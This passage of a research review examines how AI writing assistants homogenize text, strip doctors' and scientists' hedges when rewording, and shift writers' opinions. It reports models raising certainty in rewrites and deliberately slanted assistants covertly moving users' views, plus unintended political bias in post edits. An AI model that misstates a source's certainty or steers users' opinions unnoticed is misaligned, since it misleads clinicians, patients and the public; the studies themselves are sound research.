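*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) found that AI suggestions made Indian and American participants' writing more alike, mostly by changing how the Indian participants wrote. In the study, 60 people in India and 58 in the United States wrote four short texts in English, about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and an email asking a boss for leave. About half of them received autocomplete suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o, then OpenAI's latest model.

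The model's suggestions for food and festivals leaned Western, with "is pizza because" and "is christmas because" among the most common. The model behaved much the same when the researchers told it to give American suggestions, so its default was already close to American. It did adapt when a writer had already mentioned something Indian.

About 53% of the text in Indian participants' essays came from the model's suggestions, compared with 42% for Americans. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the suggestions made Indian participants write more like Americans, both in style and in their choice of food or festival. Some Indian participants described their own food and festivals as an outsider might.

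With the suggestions, Indian participants also finished each text about 35% faster and Americans about 30% faster. Agarwal and colleagues argue that Indians had to work harder for this benefit, partly because they changed suggestions in 63.5% of texts, compared with 59.4% for Americans. That difference may be due to chance. They tested it by treating 100 resamplings of the same data as independent evidence, which makes even a tiny difference look significant.

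The participants were online workers who earned $2 for writing four texts of at least 50 words, so they had little reason to resist a suggestion. A professional writing about her own patient has more reason to, but the same mechanism could affect her. If the model's first suggestion is the most common answer, people with a less common answer have to notice that it doesn't match theirs and type over it, while everyone else can accept it.

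Vocabulary in biomedical papers is also converging on a norm set by authors from countries such as the United Kingdom and the United States. This is easier to defend than a change of content, such as when someone who planned to write about Diwali accepts the suggestion "Christmas", because a scientist can adopt standard English phrasing and still report the same result.

### Psychiatric notes on identical patients

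Testing whether models write more uniform clinical notes than doctors requires notes about the same patients. For *Comparative Analysis of Japanese Clinical Note Styles*, Arihisa, Nishiyama and colleagues (2026) wrote two fictional cases, one of depression and one of schizophrenia. Thirty-five psychiatrists and 24 internists wrote a first note on each case, 118 in total. Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, wrote up the same cases, once as a psychiatrist and once as an internist.

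Arihisa and colleagues count only eight notes written by the models, although four models writing up two cases in two roles would make 16. They treat the comparison as descriptive because there are so few notes.

The doctors' specialties were easy to tell apart by their word choice. In the depression case, psychiatrists' characteristic words included "mood" and "therapy", while internists' included "insomnia" and "SSRI", a class of antidepressants. When the models wrote as psychiatrists and as internists, five of their ten most characteristic words were the same in both roles, including "family", "patient" and "symptoms". Arihisa and colleagues conclude that telling a model it is a psychiatrist is not enough to make it write like one.

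The models' notes were also longer and more repetitive than the doctors', and the difference in length affects some of the other comparisons. When Arihisa and colleagues counted the edits needed to turn one note into another, the count clearly separated doctors from models, but most of the edits were insertions, which the models' longer notes required. Three other measures, which compared overlapping phrases or overall meaning, did not clearly separate the two groups.

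#### Different words for depression

Arihisa and colleagues also measured how many terms the writers used for a depressive state. They used entropy, which is higher when writers divide their choices among more terms:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of uses that went to term i. Raising 2 to the power of H gives the number of equally common terms that would produce the same entropy, which is easier to picture.

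| Writers | Entropy | Equivalent number of terms |
|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrists | 3.21 | 9.2 |
| Models as psychiatrists | 2.65 | 6.3 |
| Models as internists | 2.32 | 5.0 |
| Internists | 2.00 | 4.0 |

The psychiatrists described depression in the most varied terms, while the internists' terms were less varied than the models'. Doctors therefore don't always use more varied terms than models. When the researchers drew samples of doctors' notes as small as the models', the models' variety of terms fell largely within the doctors' range, so the difference could come from the small number of model notes. The models' notes were also more repetitive, and that difference held up better in the same check.

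None of this tests a scribe in normal use, because the models worked from a written case instead of a conversation and no doctor edited what they produced.

### Notes before and after AI scribes

The closest comparison using real patients' notes comes from Li, Zhou and Blackley (2026), who studied 6,026 outpatient notes at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, from before and after the introduction of two AI scribes, Nuance DAX and Abridge. They compared each clinician's notes with that clinician's earlier ones, so a change in who was writing can't explain the results.

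The main changes were in the history of present illness, which describes the patient's symptoms and how they developed. With both scribes, histories became longer, and their sentences were longer and more smoothly linked. They also had lower perplexity, meaning that a language model could predict their words more easily. Changes in the assessment and plan were smaller and varied between the scribes. Li and colleagues note that this part was already more structured and often followed a template.

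Lower perplexity means the histories are more predictable, but it does not directly measure whether different doctors' notes became alike. Perplexity will almost inevitably fall somewhat when one language model writes the text and another scores its predictability. Clinicians also tend to type fragments. One clinician described their own notes to Guo and colleagues as "much shorter, more bullet-pointed" than the drafts. A fragment such as "L leg pain 3/52, worse sitting" may have higher perplexity than a full sentence that gives the same facts.

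The pattern is reassuring in one respect, because we might expect large changes in the assessment if scribes were making doctors' conclusions uniform. But a measure of style could miss a change in judgement, since a different diagnosis need not alter sentence length or readability.

Clinical notes also change for reasons unrelated to AI. *Changes in Documentation After Implementing Open Notes in Mental Health Care* compared 876 notes from before and after patients gained access to them. Of 16 language features, 11 changed significantly, and the notes became easier to understand. *Impact of Patient Online Record Access on Documentation*, a review of similar research, found reports that some notes became shorter, partly because clinicians stopped including hypothetical information. The results of a before-and-after study of scribes could therefore reflect other changes in the same clinics,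 even if the study compares each doctor's notes with her own earlier ones.

### The case for standard notes

Clinical notes must be usable by people who did not write them. A nurse on the next shift needs to find the plan quickly, and a researcher who searches 10,000 records for black stools will miss cases if doctors describe the symptom in a dozen ways. In *Assessment of speech sound disorders*, a survey of speech-language pathologists in Iran, several clinicians complained that their profession had no common framework for documentation and that this often led to data nobody could understand.

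Hospitals were making records more uniform before AI scribes arrived. In 2016 and 2017, Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston standardised how its clinicians evaluated patients with aphasia, a loss of language that often follows a stroke. According to *Implementing a Standardized Language Evaluation in the Acute Phases of Aphasia*, one aim was to make information in the electronic record clearer. Clinicians elsewhere were already filling in templates and pasting text from earlier notes. A fair test of AI scribes would compare their drafts with those notes, not with an ideal note that a doctor wrote from scratch for each patient.

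Clinicians themselves often edit notes towards a standard. Of the 30 whom Guo and colleagues interviewed, 26 described edits to make notes more professional or quicker to review. In one example, a scribe wrote "black stool" because the doctor had used those words with the patient, but the doctor wanted "patient denies melena". Melena is the medical term for black stool that contains digested blood, so a doctor reading that note would know at once what the question was about.

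Common wording can also be fairer to writers. *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2026) warns about lost diversity but accepts that a standard language can reduce prejudice against people who write in nonstandard dialects. It may also protect writers' privacy by making it harder to infer who they are. A hospital has no good reason to deduce a radiologist's politics from the style of an X-ray report, so the failed guesses about writers' political parties are a small benefit in that setting.

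### Which differences carry information?

A difference between two notes matters if losing it would change what a reader does. In the fictional depression case, one psychiatrist recorded "mild suicidal ideation without a specific plan", and one internist recorded only "suicidal ideation". The extra words help the next clinician judge how urgent the danger is. If a scribe reduced both notes to the shorter phrase, the notes would be more alike and easier to search, but the next clinician would have to ask the patient again.

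Terms that look like synonyms can also differ in meaning. When Arihisa and colleagues measured variety, they grouped "depressed mood", which can describe a symptom, with "major depressive disorder", which is a diagnosis. If a model always used the second term, notes would be more consistent, but some patients' notes would express more certainty than the doctor had.

Clinicians interviewed by Guo and colleagues gave similar examples. One said that a draft might record a "fractured wrist" without giving the location of the break or the type of surgery. Rheumatologists, who treat diseases such as arthritis, said that drafts often failed to record whether a patient's disease activity was low, moderate or high. A subspecialist complained that the drafts "sounded like an internal medicine doctor". Of the 30 clinicians, 25 described edits to make notes more precise or complete for their specialty.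 Slightly more described edits towards a professional standard, so most wanted both standard terms and specific findings in the same note.

A patient's own words can also be evidence. Sourati and colleagues point out in their review that people at risk of Alzheimer's disease may begin to leave out small words, repeat themselves and misspell. A model that polished such a person's email to a doctor could remove these signs. A scribe could do the same by turning a halting, repetitive spoken account into a fluent history. A psychiatry clinician told Guo and colleagues that the job involves working out what patients may mean as well as what they say, and called the drafted assessments "severely lacking".

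Other differences between doctors' notes come only from habit. Every doctor in the study by Arihisa and colleagues wrote about the same two fictional patients, so differences among their notes on the same patient came from the doctors. A reader who saw "melancholy" in one patient's note and "depressive state" in another's might wrongly conclude that the patients had different conditions. Removing this variation would make real differences between patients easier to see.

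Losing the differences between patients would be more serious, and none of these studies measured that loss in clinical notes. Doctors could use the same phrasing for fifty depressed patients and still record when each illness began, what made it worse and whether the patient had a plan for suicide. Perplexity can't show whether a scribe keeps those details, because a predictably phrased sentence can still record an unusual fact.

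## Why would a model strengthen a claim it was asked only to reword?

No experiment has yet established why most language models raise certainty more often than they lower it when they reword text. The leading hypothesis is preference training, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers or on a program's predictions of those ratings. There is good evidence that hedging lowers these ratings, but it comes from answers to questions, not from rewriting. Belem and colleagues tested several other explanations on the rewrites in their study. Shortening the text accounts for part of the effect, while random word choice and the model's own view of a claim seem to account for almost none of it.

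### How ratings could teach a model to drop hedges

Developers start with a base model, which has learned to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. They usually fine-tune it on example answers and then train it on preferences. The best-known form of preference training, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), works as follows:

1. The model writes two answers to a question, and a rater picks the better one.
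2. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a program that scores answers by how much raters would probably like them.
3. Developers adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

Suppose raters are asked to compare two answers to "What is the capital of Mauritania?", and slightly more of them prefer "It's Nouakchott" to "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott". The reward model learns to give hedged answers lower scores, and after many adjustments based on those scores, the language model rarely hedges. This habit could carry over to rewriting, so that the model drops the "possibly" a radiologist used to express doubt.

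In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Kaitlyn Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for each of these steps in models available in 2023. In the public rating data they examined, hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones, and boosters appeared in 2.95% of rejected texts and 2.72% of chosen ones. Raters therefore mildly disfavoured tentative answers but didn't favour emphatic ones.

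A reward model trained on these data penalised hedges heavily. Its average score was 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for statements with boosters and −1.86 for hedged ones. However, the researchers gave it only the openings of answers, such as "I think it's", so the gap might be smaller for complete sentences.

The language models changed in the expected direction too. When asked to state their confidence, the base and fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 used more hedges than boosters, while the RLHF version used more boosters than hedges. But two of the smaller chat models, LLaMA-2 7B and Claude Instant, still used more hedges, so preference training does not always have this result.

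The rating data have another weakness. An answer that hedges may also be vaguer or more often wrong, and raters could have rejected it for that reason. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, avoided this problem by scoring the same answer with and without the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". They argue that a good reward model r should rank the four possibilities in this order:

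r(correct) ≥ r(correct, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, hedged) ≥ r(wrong).

Fein and colleagues tested four recent reward models and the older one from Kaitlyn Zhou's study. All five scored a wrong answer higher without a hedge than with one. When they hedged only the correct answer, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6%. Reward models newer than those of 2023 therefore still penalise hedging. But the researchers did not examine how much of this penalty passes to a language model during training.

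Developers could also teach a model to sound decisive without using raters. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that most benchmarks mark answers only as right or wrong. A model with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 points on average by guessing and nothing by answering "I don't know". This incentive applies less obviously to rewording, which doesn't involve guessing an answer.

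A bias against hedges also would not explain all of the rewriting results. Two of the models sometimes strengthened findings that had few hedges to remove, for example by changing "We show" to "proves". The reward model in Kaitlyn Zhou's study scored boosters below plain statements, so training on its scores should have discouraged words like "proves".

To test the effect of preference training directly, researchers would give one model the same sentences before and after that training. Belem and colleagues compared only finished models, and they describe preference training as a possible explanation that their results do not establish.

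### The habits of a genre

A model may instead follow the conventions of a genre regardless of the source's wording. Science news often states findings without hedging, and models learn from a lot of it. This could explain why the models changed certainty more often in news rewrites than in plain paraphrases, and why several of them opened with phrases such as "Scientists have discovered".

The models changed the level of certainty less often in radiology, which has well-established conventions for grading doubt. Belem and colleagues offer another possible reason. A model may have seen similar scientific claims in training and use familiar, more confident wording, whereas it has no earlier information about a particular patient.

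Genre can't be the whole explanation, because plain paraphrasing doesn't change the genre and still altered the certainty of many scientific findings. Genre also doesn't determine whether a model strengthens or weakens a claim, since GPT-5.4 received the same news prompt as the other models but weakened claims more often than it strengthened them.

*Preserving Pragmatic Integrity*, a research abstract, suggests that the problem may start with how people prepare training text. Transcript editors often delete filled pauses and restarts, which can signal that a speaker is unsure. A model trained on the cleaned version might learn to sound surer than the speakers did. The abstract describes a plan to test this on more than 700 interviews from a Brazilian television programme, but gives no results.

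### Length, belief and chance

Hedges add words, so a model may remove them when it shortens a sentence. In one radiology report, the outline of the heart "appears top normal in size". In the shorter rewrite, the heart "is a normal size". The rewrite lost "appears", which marked the radiologist's caution, and "top", which placed the heart at the upper limit of normal.

Belem and colleagues used a regression, a statistical method for separating the contributions of several factors, to see how much length mattered. Shorter rewrites were more likely to raise certainty (coefficient of −0.96 for relative length). But news rewriting still raised certainty more than paraphrasing did (coefficient of 0.74) after the researchers accounted for length, similarity of meaning and differences between models.

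Several models still raised certainty in about 45% to 55% of news rewrites when the rewrite's length was within one word of the source. Changing a verb can be enough to raise certainty. A paper reported that three in four participants "perceived" alcohol advertisements to breach an industry rule, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that they "identified" the advertisements as violating one. Both sentences have 19 words, but the rewrite presents the participants' opinion as a fact they had noticed.

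Matching total length is an imperfect control, though. A news rewrite can delete "may" and use the space for "Scientists have discovered", so a hedge may still have been cut to make room for other words.

A model might also strengthen claims it agrees with and weaken those it doubts. To test this, Belem and colleagues asked each model about the scientific claims and used its answers to score how strongly it supported or opposed each one. They compared these scores with the changes in certainty using Kendall's tau, which measures how closely two rankings agree. The result was about −0.1, which means that, ignoring ties, the rankings agreed on about 45% of pairs of claims and disagreed on 55%. The relationship was therefore weak and in the opposite direction to the one the explanation predicts.

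This is good evidence against a simple effect of belief, at least for scientific claims. Familiar wording could still have an effect, since a model can reproduce a common phrase without supporting the claim when asked about it.

Chance, the remaining candidate, does not seem to explain the distortion. Models usually pick each word partly at random from the more likely options. If "indicates" has a probability of 60% and "suggests" has 40%, a model will write "suggests" about four times in ten. When Belem and colleagues removed this randomness by making the models always choose the most likely word, distortion increased, mostly because more claims became stronger. In the example, the model would write "indicates" every time. Random choice therefore seems to preserve some hedges that the model would otherwise lose.

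### Why preference training may also reduce variety

Preference training could make texts more alike through a related process. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), raters tend to favour answers to which a base model assigns high probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Even a reward model that predicts these raters' choices perfectly will therefore favour conventional answers.

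In a simple mathematical model of this bias, training raises the probability pᵢ of each wording to a power γ greater than 1 and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

new pᵢ = pᵢ^γ ÷ Σⱼ pⱼ^γ.

Suppose a base model continues "The increased space" with "reflects" 60% of the time and "may reflect" 40% of the time. If γ is 3, "reflects" rises to 77% and "may reflect" falls to 23%. Wording that was already common becomes more common, even if raters never considered certainty.

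Fully trained models sometimes overwhelmingly favour one answer. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that the models it tested gave the same option in more than 94% of calls, on prompts where every option should have been equally likely. The paper traces this to training after the base stage.

Different companies' models also produce similar answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each. The average cosine similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a social media page about success. If professionals' tools behave like this, a hospital that uses several companies' models may get less variety than it expects.

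Jiang and colleagues also collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers. Reward models' scores matched the average human rating less well when people disagreed about an answer or rated the alternatives about equally. A reward model may score one of two equally good answers higher, and training would then favour that answer. But the researchers did not trace the similarity between models to this cause, and they leave open whether it comes from shared training data, preference training, memorisation or models learning from one another's output.

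The similarity scores also overstate the problem. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to the same request score as more similar because they share a topic and a format, even when their ideas differ. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% still scored above 0.8, the level the earlier paper had treated as strong convergence. The earlier paper's pairs passed that level two to three times as often, so shared topic and format don't explain all of the similarity. Neither study had people answer the same requests, so they can't show whether the models' answers were less varied than people's would have been.

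Schaeffer and colleagues accept that models favour certain ideas. When they asked 15 recent models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. The rest used a wide range of less common images, and different prompts increased the variety.

#### Which stage of training reduces variety

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked the loss of variety through the training of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published a version from every stage. They measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning, across 15 tasks. The Think models learned from the worked reasoning of two other models, while the Instruct models learned from more varied examples. The table gives each stage's effect as a percentage of the base model's variety.

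| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on examples | −62 | −38 |
| Preference training | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | +4 | −5 |
| Variety left at the end | 38 | 34 |

Preference training removed a substantial share of the variety in Instruct but almost none in Think, which had little left by then. Fine-tuning on examples had the larger effect in both lines. The Instruct figures are harder to interpret because its developers started from the fine-tuned Think model, so the new examples restored some variety before preference training reduced it again.

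Training examples can also teach a model very specific habits. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one open model's habit of writing about a lighthouse and a man called Elias to 3,053 stories in its later training data. A model could pick up a stock phrase for a diagnosis in the same way, regardless of what raters thought of the phrase.

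Some of the lost variety was not worth keeping because it came from wrong answers that training had eliminated. The finished models in both lines also beat the base model in more than 97% of creative writing comparisons. A clinic would be right to give up some variety for fewer mistakes.

### Do lost hedges and lost variety have the same cause?

Less varied wording and greater certainty could share a cause. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes a process called preference collapse, in which training leads a model to ignore alternative answers that may be correct. Probability then concentrates on one answer, and the model becomes more confident in it. The experiment in which models always chose the most likely word also fits a shared cause, because that setting removes variety in word choice and it also increased certainty.

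A loss of variety can also hide a model's uncertainty. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, asked models each question ten times. All ten answers had essentially the same meaning for 1.0% of questions with the base version of Qwen3 14B and 28.5% with the finished version. On those questions, checking whether the answers varied was no better than chance at detecting uncertainty. The probabilities the model assigned to individual words still gave some indication of whether it was right. The effect was much smaller in other model families, at 5.5% for a small Llama model and 1.0% for Mistral 7B.

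However, text can lose variety without losing caution. If "may reflect" had started at 60% in the toy calculation, it would have risen to 77%, and the texts would have become more alike and more cautious. Favouring the usual wording makes text more certain only where that wording is more certain than the alternatives. This could help explain why the same model can raise certainty in one kind of text and lower it in another.

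The two losses also occurred at different stages of training in the models studied. GPT-3 lost its preference for hedges only at the RLHF stage, while Olmo's Think line had lost most of its variety before preference training began. However, these are different models, and none of these studies measured both losses in the same rewrites. A partly shared cause is therefore plausible, but a hospital that switched to a model with more varied output could not assume that the new model would preserve doctors' hedges better.

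### What the user asks for

The wording of a user's prompt also affects how certain a model sounds. *Demands Are All You Need* (2026) put 100 questions to GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each in three tones. One version invited caveats, one added nothing, and one demanded a straight answer with "No maybes, no qualifiers". GPT-4o mini scored the 900 answers for hedging from 0 (none) to 4 (excessive).

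| Type of question | Invited caveats | Nothing added | Demanded a straight answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion, such as whether remote work is better | 2.38 | 1.59 | 0.43 |
| Fact, such as who wrote *Hamlet* | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

The large fall on opinion questions isn't purely an effect of tone, because "No maybes, no qualifiers" is an instruction to leave out hedges, and the models mostly followed it. A cleaner test would make the request more urgent without mentioning qualifiers. The scoring was also approximate. When a person checked 100 answers, their score matched GPT-4o mini's exactly in 67 cases and was within one point in 92.

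In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered that eating meat is unethical, then added that the user's request for no qualifiers had made this answer misleading. A professional who copied only the first sentence would leave out that warning.

The paper suggests that raters may prefer cautious answers to controversial questions, in which case preference training would teach models to hedge more on those topics. The experiment did not test this, and preference training appears to make models hedge less on factual answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 hedged more than the other two models on average, yet it strengthened about half of the findings it rewrote as news in a study by Belem and colleagues. How much a model hedges its own answers is therefore a poor guide to whether it will keep the hedges in text it rewrites.

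None of this shows how much a similar demand would change a rewrite. If a doctor asks a model to make a paragraph sound more confident, she has requested a stronger claim, so the result isn't certainty distortion, which covers only rewrites meant to preserve meaning. "Make this more professional" is more ambiguous. She may want correct grammar and standard terms but get the assertive style of a business email. In a radiology report, "cannot exclude pneumonia" is already professional wording, and removing the doubt would make the report less professional.

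## Does writing with an AI change what the writer thinks?

Writing with an AI can change what the writer thinks, at least for a short time. In three large experiments, people who wrote about a public issue with a deliberately slanted AI assistant moved towards the assistant's side, both in their text and in a survey afterwards. Most of them did not notice the slant. However, the participants were not writing as professionals, and the researchers measured their opinions but not their confidence in those opinions.

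### An assistant that took sides

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, ran the first large experiment on whether writing with an AI changes the writer's views. They asked 1,506 adults in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society, as a reply in a mock online discussion. About a third wrote unaided. The others had an assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused, powered by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. For half of these writers, the suggestions supported the view that social media is good for society, and for the other half they supported the opposite view.

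The software slanted GPT-3's suggestions by adding a hidden instruction to explain why social media is good (or bad). GPT-3 still tended to follow writers who argued strongly for the other side, so the researchers inserted a second instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. With both instructions in place, 86% of GPT-3's full-sentence suggestions supported the intended side.

Independent judges then labelled the sentences in the posts. Unaided writers argued that social media is good in 28% of their sentences and bad in 38%. Writers with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that it is good, and those with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad.

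Some of this effect came from convenience. The posts of people who finished in under 160 seconds moved 0.38 points towards the assistant's side on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.20 for people who took four to six minutes. But few participants accepted everything the assistant suggested. On average, they wrote 63% of their sentences without help and took only 11.5% entirely from the assistant.

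The survey afterwards asked whether social media is good for society. Of the people who had used the favourable assistant, 45% said yes, compared with 35% of those who wrote unaided. Across all the answers, the favourable assistant shifted opinions by 0.22 standard deviations, and the critical assistant shifted them by 0.19 in the other direction. Both effects are small by the usual conventions.

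The posts had shifted by about 0.5 standard deviations, more than twice as far as the survey answers. The two measures are not strictly comparable, since a single survey question is a crude test of opinion, but the gap suggests that some people posted arguments they did not fully accept.

Jakesch and colleagues did not ask for opinions before the task, because people who have just stated a view may feel bound to defend it. Random assignment makes the comparison between groups fair, but the results can't show how much any one person's opinion changed. They also can't show whether the writing itself mattered, because the unaided group never saw the assistant's arguments. People might have changed their minds just as much after reading the same points in a leaflet.

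### Reading the arguments or writing with them

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) tested that possibility in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people in total. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both experiments in detail.

In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. One group wrote unaided. Another wrote with a GPT-3.5 assistant that suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing. A third group read a list of the assistant's arguments, then wrote without it.

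The people with the assistant ended up nearly half a point more favourable to testing, on a five-point scale, than the unaided group. The assistant also had a stronger effect than the list, so new information can't explain the whole shift. But the comparison doesn't isolate the act of writing, because people saw the list once, before they started, while the suggestions appeared repeatedly, when people were looking for something to say.

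The second experiment measured how each person's opinions changed. The researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before the writing task, then assigned each person one of four topics: the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, now powered by GPT-4, leaned conservative on some topics and liberal on others. People who used it moved from their earlier opinions towards the assistant's position, while the control group did not. The effect is therefore not limited to one topic or political direction.

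#### Few people noticed, and warnings didn't help

In the earlier experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, only 10% of people who agreed with the assistant thought its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. More than half of those who disagreed still called the suggestions balanced and reasonable. Most participants in the newer experiments also thought the assistant was balanced and denied that it had influenced them.

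Mor Naaman, an information scientist who worked on both studies, called this "the subtlest of manipulations" in an interview for the Science News article *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. "Manipulation" fits an experiment in which researchers chose the slant, but an ordinary product may have a slant that nobody intended.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues expected a warning to help, because similar warnings have worked against misinformation. In the second experiment, they told some people about the bias before the task and others immediately after it. Neither message reduced the shift. Williams-Ceci, the lead author, told Dolan that a warning might have to appear beside each suggestion to work, which the team has not yet tested. Telling employees in a training session that the drafting tool can be biased may therefore not protect their judgement.

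### Do people come to believe what they have written?

The researchers suspected from the start that writing itself changes opinions, because older psychology experiments had found that people's attitudes can follow their behaviour. Williams-Ceci described three ways this could happen. A teacher with no firm view on standardised tests might, for example, accept a sentence saying the tests show which pupils need help.

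- When the survey asks for her opinion, she may remember having argued for tests and infer that she supports them (self-perception).
- She may feel uneasy about having written something she only half believed, and adjust her opinion to match (cognitive dissonance).
- She may have the arguments for tests fresh in her mind and the arguments against them less so (biased scanning).

Williams-Ceci said that the experiments were not designed to tell these apart. One result counts against the simplest version of the idea, that people come to believe the sentences they accept. In the first experiment, about 30% of the people with the assistant accepted none of its words, yet their opinions moved too.

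This result needs care because the people who accepted nothing from the assistant chose to do so and may have differed from the rest. Jakesch and colleagues found that people who disagreed with the assistant accepted less from it. If the same was true here, the people who accepted nothing probably started out more sceptical of testing than average. That makes it more surprising that they ended up closer to the assistant's side than the unaided group did.

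#### Suggestions that interrupt thinking

An AI's suggestions can change what a person writes even if the person rejects all of them. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, interviewed 19 people immediately after they had written about social media with a slanted AI assistant, and replayed each session on screen to help them recall their thoughts. Many said that suggestions arrived while they were still working out their own ideas, and that they began asking themselves whether they agreed with the suggestion instead of what they thought about social media.

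Participants sometimes accepted a suggestion simply because they saw nothing wrong with it. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but accepted critical suggestions about fake news and harassment because they "weren't wrong". Another disagreed with a suggestion and wrote a rebuttal, so the assistant still determined the topic. Participants generally felt in control because they could delete anything they disliked, but they could not choose which ideas the assistant suggested.

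Bhat and colleagues then analysed logs of 1,291 writing sessions from the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues. The odds that a topic, such as loneliness, appeared in a post were 3.97 times as high if the writer had seen at least one suggestion on it. The odds were still 1.65 times as high when the researchers counted only the words writers had typed themselves.

The writers' own text probably explains part of this link, because GPT-3 continued whatever they had typed. Someone already writing about loneliness would have received suggestions about loneliness. Bhat and colleagues accept that their study is not strictly causal. The comparison between the randomly assigned groups is better evidence that the assistant influenced what people wrote. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than unaided writers did, while those with the favourable one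 wrote more about global connections and staying in touch with friends.

In the logs, people also took about 31% of their text from the assistant but finished only about 7.5% sooner, which suggests that judging suggestions takes effort.

These findings fit biased scanning a little better than self-perception, because a suggestion can bring an idea to mind even if the writer rejects it. They also fit another result from Jakesch and colleagues, whose participants leaned towards the assistant's side from their first sentence. If the assistant had persuaded people gradually, one argument at a time, the lean should have grown as they wrote. But no experiment has yet shown the same suggestions at the same moments to people who could insert them and people who could only read them, which would directly test whether writing the words matters.

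### Essays that took no side

Most commercial assistants don't have instructions to argue for one side. Abdulhai and colleagues studied ordinary use of a model by asking 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Forty-five had no access to AI, and 55 could use GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, however they chose.

Of the 55 people with access to the model, 28 generated less than 40% of their text with it, including 12 who refused to generate any. The other 27 relied on it heavily. GPT-4o, a larger model, then classified every essay as for, against or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than in the group without AI.

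The 68.9% figure is a relative increase, not the share of heavy users' essays that were neutral. If 30 in 100 essays had been neutral without AI, for example, an increase of 68.9% would bring the number to about 51.

More importantly, the comparison between heavy users and other participants was not randomised. Abdulhai and colleagues randomly decided who could use the model, but participants chose how much to use it. People with no strong opinion about money and happiness might write neutral essays anyway, and might also be happy to let the model do most of the writing. This would make heavy users' essays look more neutral even if the model had no effect.

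A fairer test would compare all 55 people who had access with the 45 who didn't. If the light users were no more neutral than the people without AI, the increase would be about half as large, around 34%. With 100 participants, it would be hard to tell an increase of that size from chance.

Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the heavy users' essays failed to convey their actual opinions. That may be true, since these users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than the group without AI did, but the two groups were about equally satisfied with their essays. The study also measured stance only from the essays. To show that an essay misrepresents its author, researchers would need to know what the author thought about money and happiness before writing it.

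### Small shifts in political posts

A model can also shift a position that a writer has already put into words. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Hasso Plattner Institute and the University of Oxford, tested this with nine models from five families. The researchers asked the models to improve people's Twitter posts and to turn short arguments into new posts, while keeping the user's voice and meaning. The texts covered 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control and nuclear energy.

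Tsirtsis and colleagues scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) with a set of five classifiers, which compared it with texts that people had already labelled. The bias in a rewrite was

β = y − x,

where x is the score of the original and y the score of the rewrite. Suppose a model moves a mildly feminist post from 0.60 to 0.70 and an anti-feminist post from 0.20 to 0.30. In both cases β is 0.10, but the first author now sounds more committed and the second less so.

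When Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, improved the Twitter posts, the average bias was statistically significant on every topic and favoured the proposition or person in question on all except atheism. Other models showed similar patterns, though a few combinations of model and topic had no clear bias. According to the University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation* (2026), the models were typically biased towards gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism, and against atheism and the death penalty.

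The main analysis measured how far posts moved while staying on the same side. It left out rewrites that had crossed to the other side, because a user would be unlikely to publish one. The results were similar when the researchers included those rewrites. The university's summary says the models changed "the direction of posts", which could be misread as meaning that supporters became opponents.

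The models' biases were also moderately correlated (0.41) with the opinions they gave when asked directly. For scientific claims, by contrast, Belem and colleagues found that a model's support for a claim barely predicted whether its rewrite would sound more certain. A model's opinions may have more influence on its edits when the posts are political. But the link was unreliable. The models expressed positive opinions of atheism, for example, but still tended to edit posts against it.

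#### From one post to a whole network

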